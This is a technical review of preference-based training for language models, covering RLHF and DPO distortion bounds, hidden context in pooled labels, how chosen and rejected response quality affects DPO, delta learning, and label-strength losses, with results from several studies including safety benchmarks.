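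With no limit on how far the model can move from its reference, the worst-case distortion of standard reward-based training is at least about k and at most on the order of k². With such a limit, it can grow exponentially with k. If the choice of one response in a pair also depends on the other, k no longer bounds the distortion. DPO has the same distortion in their analysis. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative, seeks a policy that no other policy would beat in direct comparisons, and its worst-case distortion is only about k/2. It would choose A in the three-response table, because A beats both others. All these bounds are for the worst-case population, so they don't predict the loss on an ordinary dataset.

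### The incentive to misreport

Voters can manipulate a Borda election, and Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that annotators can manipulate pooled training in the same way. Suppose the three contexts in their table are three groups of annotators. If everyone labels honestly, the 60% who value A at 10 end up with B. They can't help A by choosing it more often, since they already choose it every time. But a third of them could claim to prefer C to B. B would then beat C in 70% of comparisons instead of 90%, B's Borda count would fall to 0.53, and A would win with 0.57. The false labels would all be on comparisons between B and C, so checking the labels on A would not reveal them.

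The tactic works only if training then favours the response with the highest score. SFT on the chosen responses does not, so a label that puts C above B only moves a little probability from B to C, which an annotator who prefers B would not want.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) report a related result for reward-based training in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They assume that each person's values are a weighted sum of fixed features, and that the trained model chooses between two options with the probabilities implied by their fitted scores, rather than always choosing the higher-scoring one. If annotators always choose the response they prefer, and each supplies the same share of labels on every question, training on the pooled labels is equivalent on average to picking one annotator at random and following that person's choices.

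That procedure is strategyproof. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the term to mean that no annotator can gain by labelling according to false preferences, whatever the others do. The result depends on labels that show only which option an annotator prefers. If the labels also reflect how strongly they prefer it, someone who would honestly choose A 73% of the time may gain influence by always choosing it.

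### What pooled labels cannot reveal

Pooled labels do not contain enough information for any method to recover the average value people place on each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations. In both, A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, an average of 1. In the second, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, an average of −1. If people always choose the response they value more, A and B each win half the labels in both populations. Any method that uses only the labels must therefore give the same answer for both populations, and that answer will be wrong for at least one of them.

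Shirali and colleagues extend the proof to people who choose probabilistically. In one of their examples, 90% of people slightly prefer B to A, valuing B at 1 and A at 0.5, while the other 10% find B offensive and value it at −10 and A at 0.5. B wins 56% of the labels even though its average value is −0.1 and A's is 0.5. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives A and B equal probability, the DPO optimum would make B about 11 times as likely as A.

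If the developer knows which labels came from the same person, the method of Shirali and colleagues can estimate how much people disagree about a pair and use the estimate to correct DPO approximately. To reach the right target exactly, they have one member of each group label every pair, then train only on the pairs where all groups agree, discarding the rest. This works because, if two groups have score gaps g₁ and g₂, the odds that both choose A rather than both choosing B are e^(g₁+g₂), which depends only on the sum of the gaps. They prove that with more than three groups, no loss that depends on a pair only through the model's and the reference model's probabilities can use the disagreements and still reach the target.

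Other proposals change the label or the score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, describes an argument for replacing binary labels with three-way or richer feedback. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. A more direct solution is to record the context.

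### Splitting the reward error in two

A reward model that takes context into account can err in predicting which response is better in a given context or in identifying which context applies. Pitis and colleagues derive a bound that separates these two kinds of error.

For a prompt and two responses, let Δ_z be the true difference in value in context z, and p(z) the probability of that context given the prompt. The overall difference is then the average Δ = Σ p(z)Δ_z. The reward model has its own estimates, Δ̂_z and p̂(z), and combines them in the same way. Its error is

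Δ − Δ̂ = Σ p(z)Δ_z − Σ p̂(z)Δ̂_z

Adding and subtracting Σ p(z)Δ̂_z and regrouping gives

Δ − Δ̂ = Σ p(z)[ Δ_z − Δ̂_z ] + Σ Δ̂_z[ p(z) − p̂(z) ]

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z)·|Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z|·|p(z) − p̂(z)|

The sum over |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| is the prediction error, which measures errors in the predicted preferences within contexts. The sum over |p(z) − p̂(z)| is the inference error, which measures errors in the inferred probabilities of the contexts. A context in which the model predicts no difference between the responses adds nothing to the inference error.

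The 70/30 example illustrates the bound. The true average gap was 0.88, and the pooled reward model learned 0.66. A model would also arrive at 0.66 if it had both gaps exactly right but gave context 1 a probability of 65% instead of 70%. Its prediction error would be zero, and its inference error would be 0.22, the entire shortfall. Getting the context wrong can cause a much larger error when one context certainly applies. If context 1 applies and the model uses the gap for context 2, it estimates −2.2 when the true gap is +2.2, an error of 4.4.

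For the bound, Pitis and colleagues assume that an annotator given a specific intention follows the Bradley-Terry model, and that an annotator infers an intention if the prompt leaves it open. They also define the overall difference as an average over intentions, which assumes that an ideal annotator would judge this way. They acknowledge that standard training does not recover this average, so even a reward model that fitted the pooled labels perfectly would be 0.22 off in the example. They must also assume that an ordinary reward model, which has no separate estimate of the context, behaves as if it had one.

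The bound does not restrict what counts as a context. If the context is "The preferred response is A", any model that follows it will choose A, and the prediction error is zero. But someone still has to choose between that context and "The preferred response is B", which is the same problem as choosing between the responses, so all the difficulty moves into the inference error. High accuracy with such contexts would show that a model can follow an instruction, but it would not explain why people prefer A.

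Pitis and colleagues treat this as one extreme. At the other, there is no context and all the error is prediction error. They conjecture a smooth trade-off in between, and in their tests accuracy fell as the contexts became less specific. Some realistic contexts nearly identify the preferred response. For example, the first sentence of the second pizza essay includes the phrase "an economic perspective", and the criterion that favours that essay is about pineapple's "economic impact". A user profile that predicts one person's choices across hundreds of unrelated prompts explains much more, because nobody could have written it by looking at the two responses in a single pair.

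### Why balanced reversals leave a context-blind model at 50%

Every preference in the RPR datasets reverses under a second context. A predictor that is not given the context chooses the same response both times, so it is correct in only one of the two contexts. Its accuracy is therefore 50%, however accurately it predicts general writing quality. The nine models that Pitis and colleagues tested without context scored between 49% and 52%. The small differences from 50% could come from ties, or from a test that did not include both contexts for every preference.

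A reward model trained on such data without the context also learns no preference between the responses. Each response wins half the time, so the best score gap is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, and the loss can't fall below 0.69. DPO starts at that loss, and the gradients from the two opposite labels cancel exactly, so the reference model is already the best solution. SFT does change the model, because it trains on both responses and the model learns to write each half the time. An improvement after SFT on balanced data would therefore not be evidence that the model had learned a preference.

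Labels can also reverse in only some of a dataset's pairs, and this is then not visible in the overall accuracy. In *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024) simulated two equally large groups of users choosing between numbers from 0 to 1. Both groups preferred the larger number below 0.5, but above 0.5 one group preferred the larger number and the other preferred the smaller. A reward model trained on both groups' choices gave all numbers above 0.5 about the same score and predicted 75% of choices correctly.

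That 75% is an average over three kinds of pairs. In a quarter of the pairs, both numbers are below 0.5 and the best prediction is always right. In another quarter, both are above 0.5, the groups disagree completely, and no prediction can be right more than 50% of the time. In the remaining half, one number is below 0.5 and the other is above it, and choosing the larger is right 75% of the time. With ten earlier choices by the same user as additional input, the model's accuracy rose to 97%.

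Balance has to hold for each pair, not just for the dataset as a whole. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to elicit harmful behaviour, while most in the helpfulness part were innocent requests. Reward models trained on both parts could infer from the prompt which standard applied, so the context wasn't really hidden, even though the records omitted it. To hide it, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. The 66% in the worked example likewise holds only if the context can't be inferred from the prompt.

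## Experiments that vary the responses in each pair

Pan and colleagues tested whether chosen responses matter more than rejected ones by building many datasets from the same prompts and training the same model on each. The model was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a checkpoint released by the Allen Institute for AI that has been through SFT but not preference training. The prompts came from UltraFeedback (41,633) and Open Assistant 2, a public collection of conversations (4,603). A reward model scored responses from several sources, and the researchers selected five for each prompt, ranked best, high, medium, low and worst.

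Their main measure is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. A judge model compares a model's answers to general requests with a baseline's, and a correction offsets the judge's bias toward long answers. Tülu-3-8B-SFT scored 12.7% before DPO. The UltraFeedback results below are averages over three runs with different random seeds, all with β = 0.1.

| Chosen / rejected | Mean score of chosen | Mean score of rejected | Win rate |
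|---|---|---|---|
| Low / worst | −4.90 | −8.54 | 25.8% |
| Medium / worst | −4.18 | −8.54 | 26.7% |
| High / worst | −3.22 | −8.54 | 30.9% |
| Best / worst | −0.93 | −8.54 | 36.5% |
| Best / low | −0.93 | −4.90 | 34.5% |
| Best / medium | −0.93 | −4.18 | 34.2% |
| Best / high | −0.93 | −3.22 | 33.6% |

Raising the chosen responses' mean score by 4 points adds 10.7 points to the win rate, while lowering the rejected responses' mean score by 5.3 points adds only 2.9. Better chosen responses also widen the preference gap, but the gap cannot explain the difference, because the low/worst and best/medium datasets have similar gaps (3.6 and 3.3) but win rates of 25.8% and 34.2%.

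Open Assistant 2 showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. The win rate rose from 15.2% to 20.9% as the chosen responses improved, but stayed between 19.2% and 20.9% as the rejected ones varied. All of these runs also lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 74.3 to between 66.5 and 72.7.

As the chosen responses improved, scores rose clearly on AlpacaEval 2, on TruthfulQA (from 56.1 to 62.2) and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (from 61.4 to 64.8). But on UltraFeedback, the medium tier did slightly worse than the low tier on both IFEval and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, so Pan and colleagues overstate the result when they describe a steady rise on every benchmark.

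### Changing one side at a time

Six more datasets vary the gap and the chosen quality separately. At a roughly constant gap, better chosen responses added 8.7 and 7.1 points to the win rate. A wider gap added 4.6 and 3.0 points in two comparisons that Pan and colleagues label as having constant chosen quality. However, the mean scores of the chosen responses differed in both, at −2.98 against −3.56 in one and −5.15 against −6.59 in the other. The datasets with wider gaps had better chosen responses, so these gains overstate the effect of the gap.

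Two of the six datasets solve this problem by pairing the chosen responses of one dataset with the rejected responses of another. They also allow the opposite comparison, where the rejected responses are the same and the chosen ones differ, although Pan and colleagues do not highlight it. Every change in the table widens the gap by the amount shown.

| Side replaced | Identical side (mean score) | Gap widens by | Win rate |
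|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | Chosen (−2.98) | 1.6 | 31.6% → 33.0% |
| Rejected | Chosen (−3.56) | 3.2 | 28.4% → 29.2% |
| Chosen | Rejected (−4.90) | 0.6 | 28.4% → 31.6% |
| Chosen | Rejected (−8.08) | 3.0 | 21.3% → 29.2% |

Replacing the rejected responses adds 1.4 and 0.8 points, while replacing the chosen ones adds 3.2 and 7.9. This is the study's best evidence that the chosen side matters more. The results also suggest that the mean score does not capture everything that affects the gain, because the 3.2-point gain came with an improvement of only 0.6 in the mean, which is small compared with the chosen responses' standard deviation of about 3.7. The datasets may also differ in which models wrote the chosen responses, and the judge may prefer the style of some of those models.

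### SFT on the same chosen responses

If most of the benefit comes from the chosen responses, SFT on them should do about as well as DPO. The theory predicts this for online DPO, in which the model keeps generating new rejected responses during training. With the best responses as the chosen ones, online DPO reached a win rate of 37.6% on UltraFeedback and continued SFT reached 35.8%. On Open Assistant 2, the win rates were 19.0% and 18.7%.

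SFT also compares well with ordinary DPO on the same chosen responses. Its AlpacaEval 2 score of 35.8% is higher than three of the four DPO results with the best chosen responses, and just below the fourth (36.5%, for best/worst pairs). On this benchmark, then, training on the chosen responses alone gives nearly the whole gain. However, all four DPO runs beat SFT on TruthfulQA (58.6 to 62.2, against 57.1), IFEval (76.0 to 77.4, against 74.1) and MMLU (62.5 to 64.8, against 61.6), so the rejected responses do contribute something there.

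### Mixing in the model's own responses

An on-policy response is one sampled from the model being trained. Pan and colleagues replaced part of their UltraFeedback data with pairs containing such responses. With the best chosen responses, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% when a tenth of the pairs were on-policy, and to 39.2% when a fifth were. The TruthfulQA score fell by about two points.

With medium-quality chosen responses, the mixtures reached 27.7% and 27.4%. Pan and colleagues compare these with 25.8%, but that figure belongs to the low/worst dataset. The matching medium/worst dataset scored 26.7%, so the gain was at most one percentage point. This correction strengthens their conclusion that on-policy data helps mainly when the chosen responses are already good.

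Their procedure makes the cause harder to identify. For each selected prompt, the starting model generated eight responses and the reward model picked the best. If this new response scored higher than the existing chosen response, it became the chosen one and the old chosen response became the rejected one. Otherwise, it replaced the rejected response. Adding an on-policy response could therefore also improve the chosen response in some pairs. This should happen less often when the existing chosen responses come from the best tier. The gain was larger there, so better chosen responses probably don't fully explain it.

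### Chosen responses weaker than the trained model

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) report in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that training with DPO on the output of a weak model can improve a stronger one. This should not happen if the chosen responses limit what DPO can achieve, as Pan and colleagues argue. Geng, Ivison and colleagues hypothesize that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses, the delta, even if the better response is no better than what the model already writes and SFT on it would be useless or harmful.

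They first removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. DPO on the remaining pairs raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 59.0, while SFT on the chosen responses lowered it to 54.0. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DPO raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5 and SFT lowered it to 56.1.

Another experiment varied the number of bold section headings in a response instead of its quality. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average. SFT on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, because the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs reduced the average to 1.1, and using pairs with three headings in both responses left it at 6.1. The model learned from the pairs whether to write more or fewer headings, but not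 how many to write. This is how DPO can produce responses better than those in its data, but it can also amplify an unwanted habit.

The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of the 3B model, so that no chosen response could be better than the model's own. DPO raised its average from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on the same responses lowered it to 62.7 and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The drop with reversed labels strengthens the evidence from the 0.4 gain, which would be weak by itself.

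Geng and colleagues ran the largest test, which modified the 2024 recipe for Tülu 3. Tülu 3's developers had collected responses from strong models, including some with about 70 billion parameters, to 271,000 prompts. GPT-4o scored the responses, at a cost of about $10,000, and the developers paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with a lower-scoring one. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the same model that Pan and colleagues used. They replaced every pair with a new one in which the chosen response always came from a small model and the rejected response from the next smaller model in the same family.

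| Training pairs (chosen over rejected) | Chosen model's own average | Tülu's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | several strong models | 63.0 |

The averages cover eleven benchmarks. The pairs from Qwen 3B did as well as the original data, although GPT-4o rated their chosen responses lower, with a mean of 3.98 out of 5 against 4.44. When used to train another model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, pairs from the same two Qwen models also matched the original preference data, with an average of 55.0 against 54.8.

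However, Qwen 3B is not really a weak teacher for Tülu. Their averages are almost equal, but Qwen scores 63.1 on a test of competition mathematics, where Tülu scores 31.2, and 17.8% on AlpacaEval 2, where Tülu scores 12.2%. Tülu improved most on these two tests, so some of the improvement may be ordinary learning from a better model.

Qwen 1.5B provides a stricter test because Tülu was already ahead of it on both benchmarks. Qwen scored 66.2 on GSM8K, where Tülu started at 76.0, and 7.2% on AlpacaEval 2. After training on pairs whose chosen responses came from Qwen, Tülu rose to 79.8 on GSM8K and 15.8% on AlpacaEval 2, widening its lead.

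Length is an unlikely explanation, because the chosen responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 tokens against 777 for the Qwen 3B pairs). But the smaller models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, so part of the delta may be that the chosen responses lack such failures.

### How much contrast a pair needs

Geng and colleagues then built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and had GPT-4o score samples of each model's responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap between the paired models' scores grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Training on responses from the 72B model paired with those from the 32B or 14B model made Tülu worse. The log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell during this training. The researchers suspect that the training suppressed good behaviour,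 since even the rejected responses came from models much stronger than Tülu.

They also compared DPO with SFT at each level of chosen quality. SFT helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than Tülu, and stronger models helped more. DPO helped at every level, but the benefit levelled off once the chosen responses came from a model about as good as Tülu. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model beat SFT on responses from the 72B model. The comparison favours DPO somewhat, because each DPO result is the best among several choices of rejected model. Tülu had also already been through SFT on strong data, which may have reduced the benefit of further SFT.

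A proof for a much simpler learner offers one explanation. The inputs are random points, and the correct label depends on which side of a plane a point lies. Each model is a vector that defines its own plane, so its accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and the true one. A student trains to prefer the labels of a better teacher, θ_c, to those of a worse one, θ_r. On average, each update moves the student in the direction

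θ_c/‖θ_c‖ − θ_r/‖θ_r‖

This difference always points partly towards the true vector, because the better teacher is closer to it. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors. When there are many dimensions and the teachers are drawn at random, those errors are almost perpendicular to the student's own, so they do little damage at first. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with 70% and 60% accuracy would help a student with 80% accuracy.

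A small example shows the limits of the proof. Let the true vector be (1, 0, 0, 0), the student (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) and the teachers (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) and (0.3, 0, 0, 0.95), which gives roughly the same three accuracies. Adding a tenth of the difference between the teachers to the student's vector raises its accuracy from 79.5% to 79.8%, but adding three tenths lowers it to 78.6%, so training must stop early.

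The proof also does not explain why SFT on weak responses does harm. In this setting, SFT moves the student towards the better teacher's vector, and adding a tenth of that vector raises accuracy to about 80.5%, which is more than the contrast achieves. The proof works best when models do not share many errors, but real models trained on similar data probably do.

### Whether both findings can hold

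The two studies disagree about whether the quality of the chosen responses limits the quality of the trained model. After training on responses from Qwen 1.5B, Tülu improved and scored 14 points higher than Qwen on GSM8K, so the chosen responses do not cap the result. The density-ratio formula is consistent with this at small β, where the optimum can be better than the average chosen response.

The quality of chosen responses may still matter more than that of rejected ones. In Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback results, even the low/worst pairs raised the win rate from 12.7% to 25.8%, more than half of the rise to 36.5% that the best chosen responses produced. Much of the gain therefore came from the contrast between mediocre responses, and better chosen responses added the rest. Pan and colleagues give no scores for Tülu's own responses, so it is unclear whether the low-tier responses were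 weaker than those.

The levelling-off that Geng and colleagues found is harder to reconcile with the steady climb in Pan and colleagues' win rates. The choice of measure probably explains some of the difference. AlpacaEval 2 is one of eleven benchmarks in Geng and colleagues' average, and its score rose most with chosen quality in Pan and colleagues' runs. Going from low to best chosen responses added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, but only about one point each on GSM8K and IFEval. Win rates decided by a judge may keep rising as the chosen responses become better written, even after accuracy has stopped improving.

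The results on the gap are also compatible if Pan and colleagues' gaps were all already past the point where the benefit levels off. Their smallest average gap, in the low/worst pairs from Open Assistant 2, was about 1 point on the reward model's scale, and it is unclear what that equals on GPT-4o's five-point scale. A direct test would score Tülu's own responses with the same reward model, then use chosen responses that score above and below them while holding the gap constant.

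### One source or two

Chosen and rejected responses from different models differ in style as well as quality. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a score for pairs that compares the wanted difference with the total difference. They call it the distance-calibrated reward margin:

DCRM = [ σ(r⁺ − r⁻) − 0.5 ] / (e + p + 1)

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are a reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses, and e is the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other. p is the absolute difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. A pair scores highly if one response is clearly better but the two are otherwise alike.

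Huang and Goyal trained small models with DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval. The judge was GPT-4o mini, so these win rates are not comparable with the earlier ones.

| Source of the pairs | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.6% | 14.2% |
| Both responses from the trained model | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Both from Gemma-2-9B | 15.9% | 24.6% |
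| Both from Mistral-7B | 15.5% | 19.4% |
| One from each, reward model picks the better | 14.1% | 20.0% |
| One from each, Gemma always chosen | 13.3% | 10.3% |

Huang and Goyal conclude that pairs from a single source work better, but those pairs also benefited from selection. The researchers sampled five responses to each prompt and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, whereas the mixed pairs used one response from each model. Taking the best of five improves the chosen response whatever its source. The Mistral pairs are the closest match to the mixed pairs, with average reward margins of 0.021 and 0.020 respectively. They worked better than the mixed pairs for Llama 2 and slightly worse for Llama 3.2, so the results are little evidence that using a single source helps in itself. Llama 2 did benefit far more from its own responses than from those of any other model.

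Across Huang and Goyal's trained models, DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the gain in win rate, only slightly stronger than those for the log-probability difference (−0.55) and edit distance (−0.51). The reward margin alone had a correlation of 0.43. They also used DCRM to select new pairs from existing responses and report better results. Han and colleagues also select pairs from a larger pool, but before the pairs are labelled. They report that their method needs fewer labels than common alternatives on film reviews and Anthropic's HH data.

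The last row of the table shows the effect of always preferring the stronger model's response, as delta learning does. Here that rule reduced Llama 3.2's win rate from 14.2% to 10.3%. On Arena-Hard, Llama 3.2 rose from 10.9% to 14.9%, but Llama 2 fell from 8.9% to 6.7%.

Two differences may explain why the rule worked better for Geng and colleagues. Their labels were more accurate when checked against a separate judge. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of them, whereas Huang and Goyal's reward model scored Gemma's response higher in about 70% of pairs. Geng and colleagues also took both responses from the same model family, which probably made their styles more alike. Gemma used more emojis than Mistral, for example, and the models trained to prefer Gemma's responses learned such differences.

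### Safety training with responses from several models

Gains on general benchmarks can come with losses in safety. Geng and colleagues tested Tülu on six safety benchmarks. Its average score fell from 93.2 to 87.3 after training on the original Tülu 3 pairs and to 85.5 after training on the Qwen 3B pairs. Most of the loss was in resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

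They suggest two possible causes. One is the prompts common to all these datasets, and the other is that the Qwen delta pointed toward weaker jailbreak resistance, because Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B. The Llama result fits the first explanation better. Llama 3B is harder to jailbreak than Llama 1B, but training on the Llama pairs still lowered Tülu's resistance score from 90.1 to 82.0.

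Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with DPO on the same 10,000 safety prompts and varied the source of the responses. They tested each model on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a jailbreaking benchmark. They counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o gave the answer the highest harm rating, 5 out of 5. The table shows the success rates averaged over the six models.

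| Source of the pairs | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Chosen response from the original dataset over the model's own | 57% |
| Larger model's response over the model's own | 55% |
| GPT-4o's response over the model's own | 54% |
| Best and worst from 6 models, by reward model | 28% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 26% |
| Best and worst from 11 models, by reward model | 22% |
| Best and worst of the model's own, by reward model | 14% |

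Pairs made only from the model's own responses gave the lowest rate for each of the six models. When the researchers instead used UltraFeedback prompts and tested general abilities, the source of the responses made almost no difference.

They attribute the safety failures to pairs whose two responses are too easy to tell apart. A linear classifier separated GPT-4o's responses from the model's own almost perfectly, and the DPO loss on those pairs dropped to nearly zero within a few steps. A model could reach that loss by learning to recognise GPT-4o's style, without learning anything about safety. Across all the datasets, attack success was lowest when the two responses were moderately hard for the classifier to separate.

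The difference between 54% and 14% could come from the labels as much as from the mixture of models. In the three datasets with the highest attack success, the outside response was always the chosen one, and no one compared it with the model's own response. Wherever the model's own response was safer, the label was wrong. In all the other datasets, people or a reward model had compared the responses.

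The pools that a reward model ranked give a fairer comparison. Among these, the model's own responses still did best, but responses from eleven models led to lower attack success than responses from six, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adding models does harm.

The result also depends on how one counts a successful attack. Wang and colleagues report a second measure, which counts an attack as successful if the response contains no stock refusal phrases. By that measure, the eleven-model pool did better than the model's own responses for five of the six models and tied for the other.

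Wang and colleagues tested which cue might distinguish the chosen responses from the rejected ones. Each pair contained the original dataset's chosen response and a response from the model itself. Matching the average lengths of the two sides changed attack success only from 51% to 49%. Removing formatting marks raised it to 60%, and keeping only pairs with equal relevance to the prompt gave 53%. None of these cues explains the safety failure by itself. The researchers did not retrain on pairs made harder to separate in general, so the link between separability and safety remains a correlation.

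Training on a model's own responses does not guarantee safety either. The models that Razin and colleagues trained this way refused unsafe prompts less often than before.

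## Experiments that keep the responses and change the labels

Replacing one model's responses with another's changes their length, style and safety along with their quality. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the responses and changing only the labels. Any difference between the trained models must then come from the labels, the way the loss uses them, or chance.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

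Reward models can learn from ratings as well as comparisons. A regression reward model is trained to predict an annotator's rating of a single response by minimising the squared error. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds of label for the same responses. Annotators rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better of two responses and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both responses but not declare a tie.

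The researchers averaged the three most similar judgments of each pair. They dropped about 10% of pairs because these judgments were too far apart and 22% because they averaged to roughly zero, which left 7,118 pairs. Annotator agreement, measured by Cohen's κ (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), rose from 0.49 to 0.88, largely because the procedure discards disagreement. The results therefore apply to pairs with a fairly clear winner.

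The helpfulness ratings and stated preferences contained much the same information. The difference between two responses' ratings correlated at 0.90 with the stated preference. But when the ratings were equal, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on each kind of label and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a known better and worse response.

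| Reward model | Overall | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, direction only | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted by strength | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Ratings and comparisons did equally well once the loss used the strength of the preference. The difference of 0.3 points is smaller than the standard error of a single score, which is about half a point if every prompt counts equally. When the loss ignored preference strength, the Bradley-Terry model scored 1.5 points lower than the regression model. It was better at reasoning but worse at safety and hard chat.

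Combining the labels added 0.7 points to the regression model's score. Further training alone does not explain the gain, because continuing to train on direction-only labels gave 92.7. Still, the gain is small for a result without error ranges. The researchers reached 94.1 by extrapolating the change in the model's weights, after trying nearly 30 extrapolation factors.

More detailed labels did not always help. The annotators had also explained their preferences in writing, but a model trained to write an explanation before its verdict scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for a model trained to give only the verdict.

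Sun and colleagues kept the pairwise labels but trained a classifier to judge each response separately as chosen or rejected. On HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, over five random seeds, the classifier generally did better than a Bradley-Terry model. A reward model therefore does not seem to need a pairwise loss. These comparisons do not cover DPO, whose loss requires pairs.

### Two ways to use the strength of a preference

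Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared two losses that use strength. Let m be 1 for a slight preference, 2 for a clear one and 3 for a strong one:

L(margin) = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m )

L(scaled) = −m · log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The margin loss requires a larger gap between the two responses' scores when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss gives stronger preferences more weight, so a pair with preference strength m counts as if it appeared m times in the data.

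The two losses can rank responses in opposite orders. Suppose 60% of labels mark A as slightly better than B, and the other 40% mark B as much better than A. The scaled loss weights slight preferences by 1 and strong ones by 3, giving A a total weight of 0.6 and B a total of 1.2. It is smallest when B's score is ln(1.2/0.6), or about 0.69, higher than A's. The margin loss is smallest when A leads by about 0.4, nearly the same gap as with no strength labels. The scaled loss can therefore rank a response that a minority strongly prefers above one that a majority slightly prefers, which cannot happen when labels record only the direction of preference.

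For reward models, the scaled loss scored 92.7 on RewardBench, while the margin loss and direction-only labels both scored 91.5. *HelpSteer2-Preference* also used all three losses for DPO. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 40.4% for direction only, 41.1% for the margin loss and 41.0% for the scaled loss, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. On Arena-Hard they were 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9%, in the same order, with 95% intervals of roughly 2.7 points on either side. The paper recommends the scaled loss for DPO as well, but these results show no detectable benefit.

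### Judging which preference is stronger

People may use a strength scale inconsistently, even if they agree about which response is better. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) avoid the scale in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* by asking which of two preferences is stronger. If an annotator prefers A to B and C to D, the extra label records whether A's advantage over B is greater than C's advantage over D.

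Their loss uses the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger one:

L = −log σ( s − w )

Here s is the chosen response's DPO score minus the rejected response's in the stronger pair, and w is the same difference in the weaker pair. Training treats w as a constant because the model could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. w is also limited to between 0 and 10 to keep training stable.

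They simulated the strength judgments with UltraFeedback's scores and built two datasets. In the balanced version, every pair appears equally often as the stronger one. In the random version, they matched pairs at random, so pairs with a clear preference appear more often as the stronger one. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B, with confidence intervals over six random seeds. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the DPO score orders correctly. The first win rate is against plain DPO, with the reward model UltraRM as the judge.

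| DPO loss | Accuracy | Win rate over plain DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 71.2 ± 0.2 | – | 11.7 ± 0.7 |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2 ± 0.3 | 54.9 ± 0.3 | 11.7 ± 1.0 |
| Margin equal to score gap | 71.9 ± 0.3 | 61.3 ± 1.2 | 12.4 ± 0.7 |
| Loss weighted by score gap | 72.1 ± 0.2 | 53.7 ± 0.6 | 11.0 ± 0.8 |
| Strength judgments, balanced | 80.0 ± 0.4 | 57.8 ± 0.9 | 12.3 ± 0.7 |
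| Strength judgments, random | 71.1 ± 0.2 | 62.4 ± 1.1 | 14.2 ± 1.1 |

The balanced version raised accuracy by nearly 9 points, but the random version produced better responses without any gain in accuracy. Chittepu and colleagues found that the balanced version got more weak preferences right but more strong ones wrong. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, but a model that misjudges strong preferences probably produces noticeably worse text.

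A second epoch, or pass through the data, lowered the accuracy of the weighted loss from 72.1% to 70.0% but raised its win rate from 53.7% to 59.5%. With margins equal to the score gap, a second epoch lowered both measures. The amount of training can therefore change win rates as much as the choice of loss, and a comparison at one fixed length may favour whichever method suits that length.

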